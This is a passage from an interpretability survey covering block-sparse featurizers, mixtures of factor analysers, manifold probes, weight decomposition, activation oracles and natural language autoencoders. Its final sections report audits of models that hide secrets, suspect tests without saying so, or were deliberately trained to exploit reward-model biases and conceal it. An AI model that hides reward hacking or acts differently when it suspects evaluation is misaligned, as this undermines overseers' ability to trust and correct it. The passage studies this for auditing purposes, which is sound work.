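Some signals are not sparse in any basis. The clearest case is a signal that varies equally in every direction of a large subspace, like random noise. Rotating it changes nothing, so no basis makes it sparser. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, with perpendicular dictionary directions, the K largest coefficients capture at most about K log d / d of such a signal, where d is roughly its number of dimensions. For normally distributed noise in 1,000 dimensions, keeping the 50 largest coordinates of each sample captures about 28% of the variance. A larger dictionary would capture more, but the signal has no underlying features for it to find.

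Nobody has shown that language models contain a dense signal with many dimensions. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found is one candidate, though its origin is unknown. The dense signals that researchers understand have few dimensions. Position, uncertainty and a belief about three states each need only one or two coordinates. No change of basis makes them sparse, but an SAE with 60 active entries has room for several of them.

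Beliefs about many hidden states could be harder. Shai and colleagues point out that a simplex for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. A sparse code might work well if most states are very unlikely at any moment, but it might not if the model has to keep many possibilities open at once.

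## Which methods look for subspaces, regions or weight components instead of directions?

Bhalla and colleagues handled curved features by regrouping an SAE's entries after training. Several newer methods replace directions with subspaces, regions of activation space, curves tied to a labelled quantity, or pieces of the network's weights.

### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) is an SAE whose dictionary directions come in small groups, called blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced three versions. In the simplest, an encoder turns the activation x into a long vector z = xW + c, divided into G blocks of b numbers each. The BSF keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the activation as

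x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the k blocks it kept

where D_g holds the b directions of block g. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖².

The weekday circle would fit into one block with b = 2, because a block's coefficients, unlike an SAE's, can be negative. Rotating a block's directions within their subspace changes nothing, so only the subspace as a whole has a meaning.

This design follows from an assumption about the data. Suppose each feature has its own b-dimensional subspace and is usually absent, but when present it can be anywhere within a ball in that subspace. If an activation is the sum of the features that are present, plus normally distributed noise, then the most probable code minimises

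½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty counts blocks, regardless of how many numbers each one uses. Because the subspaces are flat, the block size has to match a feature's embedding dimension. The character-count feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it would need a block of about six dimensions.

### Tests on known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial activations, each the sum of points from a few known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions of the BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while an SAE scored about 0.53. The test data fit the BSF's assumption exactly, so the result shows that training can find the right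 subspaces when they exist, but not that real activations have this structure.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a harder version with 128 shapes, half of them straight, in 128 dimensions. The BSF scored 0.77 and an SAE scored 0.36. Regrouping the SAE's entries after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, the BSF still scored 0.77, but the best regrouped score fell to 0.59 because regrouping relies on which entries are active together.

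However, some curved shapes split across two blocks, each covering directions that the other missed. The random seed affected which shapes split, and every shape fitted into one block for at least one of ten seeds. Changing the number of blocks didn't help. Jerpelea and Ananthram then added a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. They also trained BSFs on two real vision models, where most features were spread over several blocks. So BSFs reduce the fragmentation seen in SAEs but don't remove it.

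### Description length and the dimension of a concept

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, and reconstruction error is a poor way to compare methods because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for specifying which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

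Blocks shorten the description mainly by reducing the bits needed to specify which directions are active. Specifying 64 active directions out of an SAE's 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same directions come in blocks of four, specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. Grouping shortens this part automatically, but it could lengthen the others. For DINOv3, a model that turns image patches into vectors, BSFs still gave shorter descriptions overall than SAEs at every dictionary size and level of sparsity in the main comparison, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. The accuracy target was 80% of the variance, which was enough for DINOv3's features to classify images as well as before. The main comparison covers only DINOv3, while the steering experiments used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

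In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun estimated how many dimensions a concept needs. They gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured its stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's output divided by the variance along its strongest direction. A flat, evenly covered circle has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank for DINOv3 levelled off at about 3, and a block's stable rank rarely exceeded 4. They concluded that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

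There are two reasons to be careful with this number. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so a curve with small ripples can span many more dimensions than its stable rank suggests. A block can also combine unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three directions that contained up to three separate straight features, and such a block would also look three-dimensional.

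### Curve detectors and pretzels

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Earlier work with SAEs found more such detectors, covering most of the orientations the neurons missed. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that responds to every orientation. As they rotated an artificial curve through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop. The loop's first three Fourier harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic repeats every 180°, which explains why some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

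This block has a stable rank of about 3.4 if the sine and cosine share each harmonic equally, although its first three harmonics alone take up six dimensions. The harmonics are not very surprising, because any closed loop has a Fourier series, and the theory of the months predicts one whenever similarity depends only on the difference between two angles. The more useful finding is that one unit, found without labels, covers what had looked like separate detectors.

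A BSF trained on Stable Diffusion XL had a block for pretzels. In a causal test, fixing this block at different points while the model generated an image produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The results are images, with no quantitative comparison against SAEs.

### Redirecting a robot arm

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes that comparison for models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The goal was to redirect the arm from the object named in the instruction to another object in the scene. An automated search chose a small set of features to edit, and the researchers tested the same set on new scenes. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of swapping the whole activation. Each block has three coordinates.

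| Where they edited | Blocks (coordinates) | Effect with BSF | SAE entries | Effect with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object, layer 3 | 2.15 (6.5) | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image, layer 7 | 20.4 (61) | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token that produces the action, layer 23 | 1 (3) | 99.7% | 1 | 98.2% |

BSFs needed fewer units than the SAE for two of the three edits but more coordinates for all three. The SAE was clearly more effective on the image. Blocks may be easier to interpret because there are fewer of them, but these results don't show that they give better control. The average stable rank was about 5.3 for blocks of 16, higher than in DINOv3, so the limit of 4 isn't a general rule.

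Later work has continued with images, such as *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which adds guidance from the objects in an image. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would not fit language well if applied directly, and think other kinds of representation may need units suited to structure that is hierarchical or changes over time.

### Dividing activation space into regions

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It divides activation space into K overlapping regions. Region k has a centre μ_k and a few directions, the columns of W_k, along which its activations vary. The model assumes that each activation arises in three steps. First, choose a region, with probability π_k. Then start at its centre and move a random amount along each of its directions.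 Finally, add independent noise to every coordinate, with variances Ψ. The probability density of an activation is therefore

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ)

where N is a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular activation came from each region.

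Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees, while others were broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. For 61% of the regions they checked, at least one of the three nearest neighbouring regions shared the same theme.

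An MFA can also break a concept into pieces, although the pieces are regions instead of directions. It also handles combinations poorly. An SAE or a BSF adds features together, while an MFA assigns each activation to one region, or splits it between regions when more than one is probable. If any of 100 topics could occur with any of seven weekdays, an additive model would need 107 features, but an MFA might need 700 regions. This explains why an MFA scored only 0.38 on Fel and colleagues' artificial sums. When they added the contributions of its subspaces instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88.

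### MFAs against SAEs

Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with SAEs on a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls a variable. In one set of tasks, the variable was the continent, country or language associated with an entity. MFAs beat SAEs on all six combinations of model and variable, by 4 to 14 percentage points. On continents, MFAs also narrowly beat distributed alignment search, the supervised method that Feucht and colleagues used on Llama's arithmetic.

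The other task concerned the option the model was about to choose in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma, the MFA scored 80%, the SAE 65% and distributed alignment search 92%. In Llama, the MFA scored 71%, below the 74% for ordinary principal components. When Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres in Gemma, the MFA's multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%, but its scores for continent, country and language hardly changed. An activation's position inside a region therefore carries information beyond which region it is in.

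The comparison somewhat favours MFAs because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training prompts but took the SAE scores from an earlier evaluation. Choosing which MFA components to swap required labelled examples, as it did for the SAEs.

They also steered the models by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. In Gemma, this roughly doubled the median score for expressing the intended concept fluently, compared with adding an SAE direction. In Llama, the improvement averaged about a third, with one layer as an exception. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both region and SAE steering. These results support regions as a unit for steering but don't test whether the model uses the geometry inside a region, because the steering used only centres.

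An MFA also describes an activation more briefly than an SAE does, using just a centre and an offset. On average, 96% of an MFA's description was interpretable, against 29% of an SAE's. But the figures come from different tests. Annotators judged an MFA's offset by whether it placed the activation among similar examples, while a language model judged an SAE entry by whether its existing label fitted the context.

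### Probes that follow a curve

If we already know which concept to look for, we can use labels instead of searching. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced the Manifold Probe, which needs a value of the concept for every activation, such as the year a song came out. The method assumes that an activation is the sum of a point on the concept's manifold and everything else the model represents, and that the two are independent.

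An ordinary linear probe predicts the year itself. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year to predict. It looks for a smooth function f and weights w that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

where zᵢ is the year for activation xᵢ, and the last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then fits the direction u along which the activation moves as each function changes, and the manifold is

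φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

So each w acts as a probe, and each u as the matching steering vector.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function of the release date was almost the year itself, but several others were also linearly readable. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The functions for places distinguished many individual states.

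Modell tested whether Llama uses the curve by adding the point for a target year to the activation at the end of a work's title. The completions shifted towards the target year, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and the effect disappeared by layer 20. Llama still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. But Modell multiplied the point by 100 before adding it, and compared the results with unsteered runs, not with steering along the single direction for "year". The experiment therefore shows that the subspace can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the curve affects the answer at its natural size.

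Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2025) proposed a related method in a paper on "feature fields". As Modell describes it, they divide a concept's range into bins and train a linear classifier for each. For release dates, one classifier might detect the 1970s and another the 1980s. The labels must place each activation in the right bin but needn't give an exact value. Gurnee and colleagues used the same approach for character counts. Modell's method avoids choosing bins, but it may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model.

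### Splitting the weights instead

The methods so far describe what a network represents, and leave open which weights produce or use it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece outputs u_c scaled by its input's component along v_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as features do in superposition.

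A separate network predicts how important each piece is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece has to stay at full strength. If g is 0, it should be possible to set the piece to any strength between 0 and 1 without changing the model's output. The training objective has five terms:

- Two measure how much the output changes when the unimportant pieces take other strengths. One chooses the strengths at random, and the other searches for the strengths that do the most damage.
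- One penalises the importance values, so that each token needs few pieces.
- One adds a penalty for pieces that are important on many tokens, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one piece.
- One keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix.

The search for damaging strengths should prevent tiling. Suppose a matrix copies a plane unchanged, and a decomposition splits it into twelve pieces, one for each of twelve evenly spaced directions. The output is nearly correct when only the piece nearest to the input is on, but six times too large when all twelve are on. SAE training would allow this arrangement because an SAE uses only its active entries, but VPD would penalize it because the search can turn on all twelve pieces.

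Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with from half to four times as many available pieces as in their main experiment. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time. They also tried transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and these used almost every entry available.

### What VPD found in a small language model

The model was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 pieces across 24 weight matrices, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant pieces were given random strengths, and to 2.94 when they were switched off. An error of 2.94 is about what the original model had after 12% of its training.

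VPD is meant to let the unimportant pieces be removed in any combination without much effect on the outputs, but it only partly succeeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran a 20-step search for damaging strengths for these pieces, the outputs changed moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions (0 would mean no change). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, which is far short of that goal. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

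After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 55%. With everything else switched off, 14 pieces of the model were enough to make this prediction. In the stricter test, where the researchers chose harmful strengths for the other pieces, those 14 failed completely, and a set that passed needed 158. The set of 14 therefore left out most of the computation. Removing two pieces from the original model cut the probability to 5%, so at least those two are causally important.

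VPD assumes that each token uses few pieces of the weights, rather than that activations contain few features. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, so VPD does not look for curves, and even a fixed rotation of a circle needs two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a way to group pieces into larger components but rarely used it.

### Scaling up to larger language models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models. Its method, ASPD, learns one sparse code that both rebuilds an activation, as an SAE's code does, and determines which pieces of a weight matrix are on. The pieces must also reproduce that matrix's output directly, so training does not depend on effects that pass through all the later layers.

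Cao and colleagues used ASPD and VPD to decompose one weight matrix in each of three models. They then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five examples, four of which activated the same component. For Qwen 3 8B, it scored 0.57 on ASPD's components and 0.22 on VPD's, compared with 0.20 for guessing. They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random components, while VPD's were no more specific than random. Even with ASPD, the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the others.

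For these results, Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. The features in the editing test also came from an SAE, which suits a method with an SAE-like code. ASPD scales better partly because it drops the requirement that unimportant pieces can take any strength. That requirement protected against tiling, so ASPD may fragment a curved feature much as an SAE does.

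Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into a total of 442,368 pieces. They recovered much of a known circuit that the model uses to work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Removing one pair of pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit depends on.

| Method | Labels needed | Largest test described here | Causal evidence | Assumption in place of sparse directions |
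|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | None | Vision, image-generation and robot models | Redirects a robot arm, but not clearly better than an SAE | A few low-dimensional subspaces add up |
| MFA | None to fit, some to locate a variable | Llama 3.1 8B | Swaps and steering mostly beat SAEs | Each activation belongs to one region |
| Manifold Probe | A value for every activation | Llama 2 7B | Shifts predicted years, at 100 times the fitted size | A smooth curve is added to unrelated content |
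| VPD | None | A whole model with 67 million parameters | Removing pieces changes predictions as expected | Each token uses few pieces of the weights |
| ASPD | None | One matrix of Qwen 3 8B, all of GPT-2 small | Edits are several times as specific as random ones, but still change other features more | Weight pieces read or write sparse features |

### Signals that are always present

Larger units help more with curvature than with density. A BSF still limits the number of active blocks, so a variable that is always present takes up one of them on every token. That is still better than an SAE, which uses several entries for the same variable. An MFA may do worse, because each region has its own directions. A signal that varies on every token, such as position in the text, would have to appear separately in thousands of regions and share each region's ten directions with other signals. The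 Manifold Probe does not have this problem, but someone must first know about the signal and label it.

VPD penalises pieces that are important on many tokens, yet it found two in the model's second attention layer that are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One contributes to the queries and the other to the keys, and together they make the layer attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. The effect involved several heads, including one that looked like a dedicated "previous token" head, so examining the heads one at a time would have split up this mechanism.

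## Can a more flexible decoder replace features, and when does it stop being evidence?

Every method in the previous section assumes something about the shape of a feature or of the weights that handle it. A large neural network trained to read activations needs no such assumption, and might find a circle or an onion representation that nobody thought to look for. But it might also work out an answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Suppose a model has just read "17 × 24", so its activation encodes both numbers. A powerful decoder could multiply them and output 408, even if the model never computed the product.

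### The wrong variable in Othello

The Othello-playing transformer described earlier, one of Lee and colleagues' examples, shows how this could mislead researchers. Linear probes did poorly on black against white pieces but almost perfectly on "mine" against "yours", and the two variables differ only by whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

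colour = m × t

where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe for colour does badly even if the model stores both m and t along straight directions.

A small non-linear probe can do the multiplication, so someone who started with one could have read the colours accurately and concluded that the model had a non-linear code for colour. The linear probe's failure was more useful because it led the researchers to look for a better variable.

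Interventions may not fully avoid this problem. They test what the model uses and not just what a decoder can extract, but researchers still need a decoder to decide which part of the activation to change.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the calendar experiments, Feucht and colleagues rotated the activation and swapped some of the rotated coordinates between prompts. The general version of this test replaces the rotation with any invertible function φ, called an alignment map. Researchers convert an activation h to new coordinates φ(h), replace the coordinates assigned to one variable with those from another run, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They check whether the network's output matches the output a proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap. If it matches reliably, the algorithm counts as a "causal abstraction" of the network.

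Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test means very little if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
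- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so φ can identify which inputs took part in a swap. It can then convert the resulting mixture back into an activation from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. φ is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network may be doing something different.

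To see whether training finds such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ. In each prompt of their language task, one of two named people gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible φ, this algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights on 100% of swaps, although those models can't do the task at all. So the problem also arises when the fifth assumption fails.

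Rotations were more informative because they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did, so even rotations may learn part of the task themselves.

The choice of φ also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the comparisons could be found with rotations in the early layers but mostly not by the third. With a flexible φ, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The match for one proposed algorithm, which copied the first input, stayed near 50% with every φ tested. Further tests suggested that φ was too small in that case, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a match.

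### Restricting the map

The most useful reply comes from another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, in which the match was poor when the test sentences used names absent from φ's training data. The 100% result was also on new sentences, but their names had appeared in training. A convincing test therefore has to hold back a whole category that a lookup table could not cover, rather than random examples. The calendar experiments met a version of this standard when a subspace found with ordinary sums also controlled answers about months.

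In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an older debate in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet.

Geiger and colleagues consider the task of checking whether A equals B, whether C equals D, and whether those two answers agree. One system computes both comparisons and then checks whether they agree. Another computes the comparison of A and B and the final answer, but never compares C with D. Checking whether the second system's two results agree always gives the missing comparison, so a simple invertible relabelling turns one system into the other. Which system a network implements therefore depends on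 the relabellings we allow. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which relabellings to allow.

Requiring φ to be linear would be simpler, but it isn't completely safe. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps imitate the proposed variable by linking features that have no causal connection in the model. In one test with a more expressive linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a false pathway doesn't rule out the proposed variable, because the model might store it non-linearly. *Parasite Features* recommends harder tasks, and more expressive maps when simple ones fail.

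### What linear probes can miss

Restricting decoders to linear ones also has a cost, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng calculate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a network stores m features along straight directions in d dimensions, with at most k active at once. How many dimensions does it need for a decoder to recover every feature to within a fixed error? Leaving out constant factors, the answers are

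non-linear decoder: k log(m/k) dimensions are enough

linear probes: k² log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary

Each linear probe picks up a little of every other active feature. With k active features, these errors all have the same sign in the worst case, so each has to be smaller than about 1/k of the total error allowed. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so getting the overlap below 1/k takes around k² dimensions. A non-linear decoder can instead fit all the features together by finding the combination with the smallest coefficients that produces the activation. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear decoding, but only roughly doubles them for non-linear decoding.

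All the features in this theorem lie along straight directions. A linear probe can therefore fail on a straight feature because too many other features are active, so a flexible decoder's success where a linear probe fails is not evidence that the feature is curved.

Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly changes the result. A single neuron in the next layer does much the same calculation as such a probe, so if only a more elaborate decoder can recover a feature, one neuron can't recover it either, though several layers might. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Linear probes may do much better on typical inputs if the errors have random signs and partly cancel.

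### Activation oracles

The most flexible decoders in use are language models. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. According to Anthropic, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, and its prompt contains placeholder tokens. Researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens, then ask a question such as "What is the secret word?"

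The training data has three parts. In one, the target has instructions to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its behaviour. Another has yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive. In the largest part, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the token that the activation came from. This part needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the resulting models also did well on seven classification datasets left out of training.

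The harder tests used models fine-tuned to hide something. In one, based on the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they were trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

Anthropic also worried that oracles might be too expressive. A model might represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user may be Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the model's.

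### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't answer questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises

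‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. An SAE has a similar objective, but it describes an activation with a list of active directions instead of text.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each token. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the verbaliser does not seem to rely much on a hidden code.

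NLAs could in principle read information that SAEs and linear probes miss because the model stores it non-linearly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs give no information about the geometry of a representation or the algorithm that uses it. An NLA might produce the word "Tuesday" from a point on the weekday circle, but its text would not show that the model arranges the weekdays in a circle.

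### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is a good way to use the tool because the deciding evidence did not depend on the NLA.

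No such evidence exists when the question is whether a model suspects a test without mentioning it. To estimate how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% in a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use. Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding responses.

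These differences alone are weak evidence, because benchmark problems are recognizable from their text, and an NLA that only paraphrased the prompt would produce the same pattern. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them. But rewriting a prompt changes its text as well as how the model represents the situation.

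Steering gives better evidence because the prompt stays the same. When the researchers added a vector for "this is a test", the rate went up in all six evaluations, and when they subtracted it, the rate went down, even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned being tested. So NLAs can detect such a signal, but their rates are not probabilities that the model believes it is in a test. In a scenario that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA flagged. Sampling only 50 tokens explains part of this, but the NLA also missed the suspicion at tokens right next to where Claude had written it.

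### Finding a hidden motive

Another audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

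Auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors with other interpretability tools but no NLA won less than 3% of the time. The NLA helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but it did not help them find more of those behaviours. When auditors could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help.

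Researchers can also edit an NLA's description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. A similar edit changed the planned rhyme in a poem only about half the time.

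### Paraphrasing the text

A decoder might recover the target's input text from the activation and answer the question from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two predecessors of activation oracles, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), on factual questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without training it further, while LIT trains the decoder on questions and answers about activations.

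As a control, Li and colleagues gave the model the original text and no activations. This control averaged 64% with Llama, the same as LIT and compared with 38% for Patchscopes, and it beat both methods with Ministral. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks. A benchmark like this can't show that a decoder extracts any information beyond the input text.

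Activation oracles are especially prone to this because so much of their training consists of predicting nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the problem text inversion and tests publicly released oracles on three tasks where it can't help:

- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model writes it
- recognising reasoning that the model wrote to justify a user's preferred answer, when the reasoning never mentions the user
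- identifying what information is missing from a logic puzzle.

The oracles scored at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic problems, they gave the same few numbers whatever the question. A chance-level score could also mean that the activations did not contain the answer, so such a test is most informative when a simple probe can recover the answer from the same activations. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting steering before its effect appeared in the model's text.

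In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems by training on text the target had written, improving the conversation data and using more layers. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

A text-only control gave a more encouraging result for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen 3 8B to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions contained information that the model could not easily report when asked. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone, so the information was not only in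 the activations. The verbaliser may also have made some of these inferences itself, as in Anthropic's example of the Irish user.

### Answering from the decoder's own knowledge

Li and colleagues tested whether answers come from the target or the decoder by teaching the target facts about invented people. In one dataset, each person's tastes and country matched the stereotypes their name suggests. In a second, they shuffled these details, and in a third, they invented both the people and the details. The table gives accuracy on the person's country.

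| Method | Stereotyped details | Shuffled details | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |

LIT did well only when the decoder could guess the country from the name. When Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the target, on the invented facts, the decoders answered between 12% and 50% of questions correctly, depending on the method and the type of detail. A faithful decoder could have answered correctly only by chance. But each type of detail had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses.

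The best control is therefore a fact stored only in the target model and absent from the text. The Taboo models come close, because the decoder's training never involved the secret word's role. Anthropic's oracles read the activation at the token just before the model's reply, so hints in that reply could not have revealed the word. According to *Activation Oracles*, oracles can also recover biographical facts that fine-tuning added to a model, so Li and colleagues' negative results do not apply to every verbal decoder.

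NLAs pass similar tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining, to twelve Taboo models. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used the difference between each Taboo model's activations and those of its original model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

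The audit of the misaligned Haiku lacked this control. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. An activation about chocolate might have led the verbaliser to produce details of the study from its weights. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this, because it shows that the choice of activation mattered. Starting the verbaliser from the model as it was before the misaligned training would be a cleaner test.

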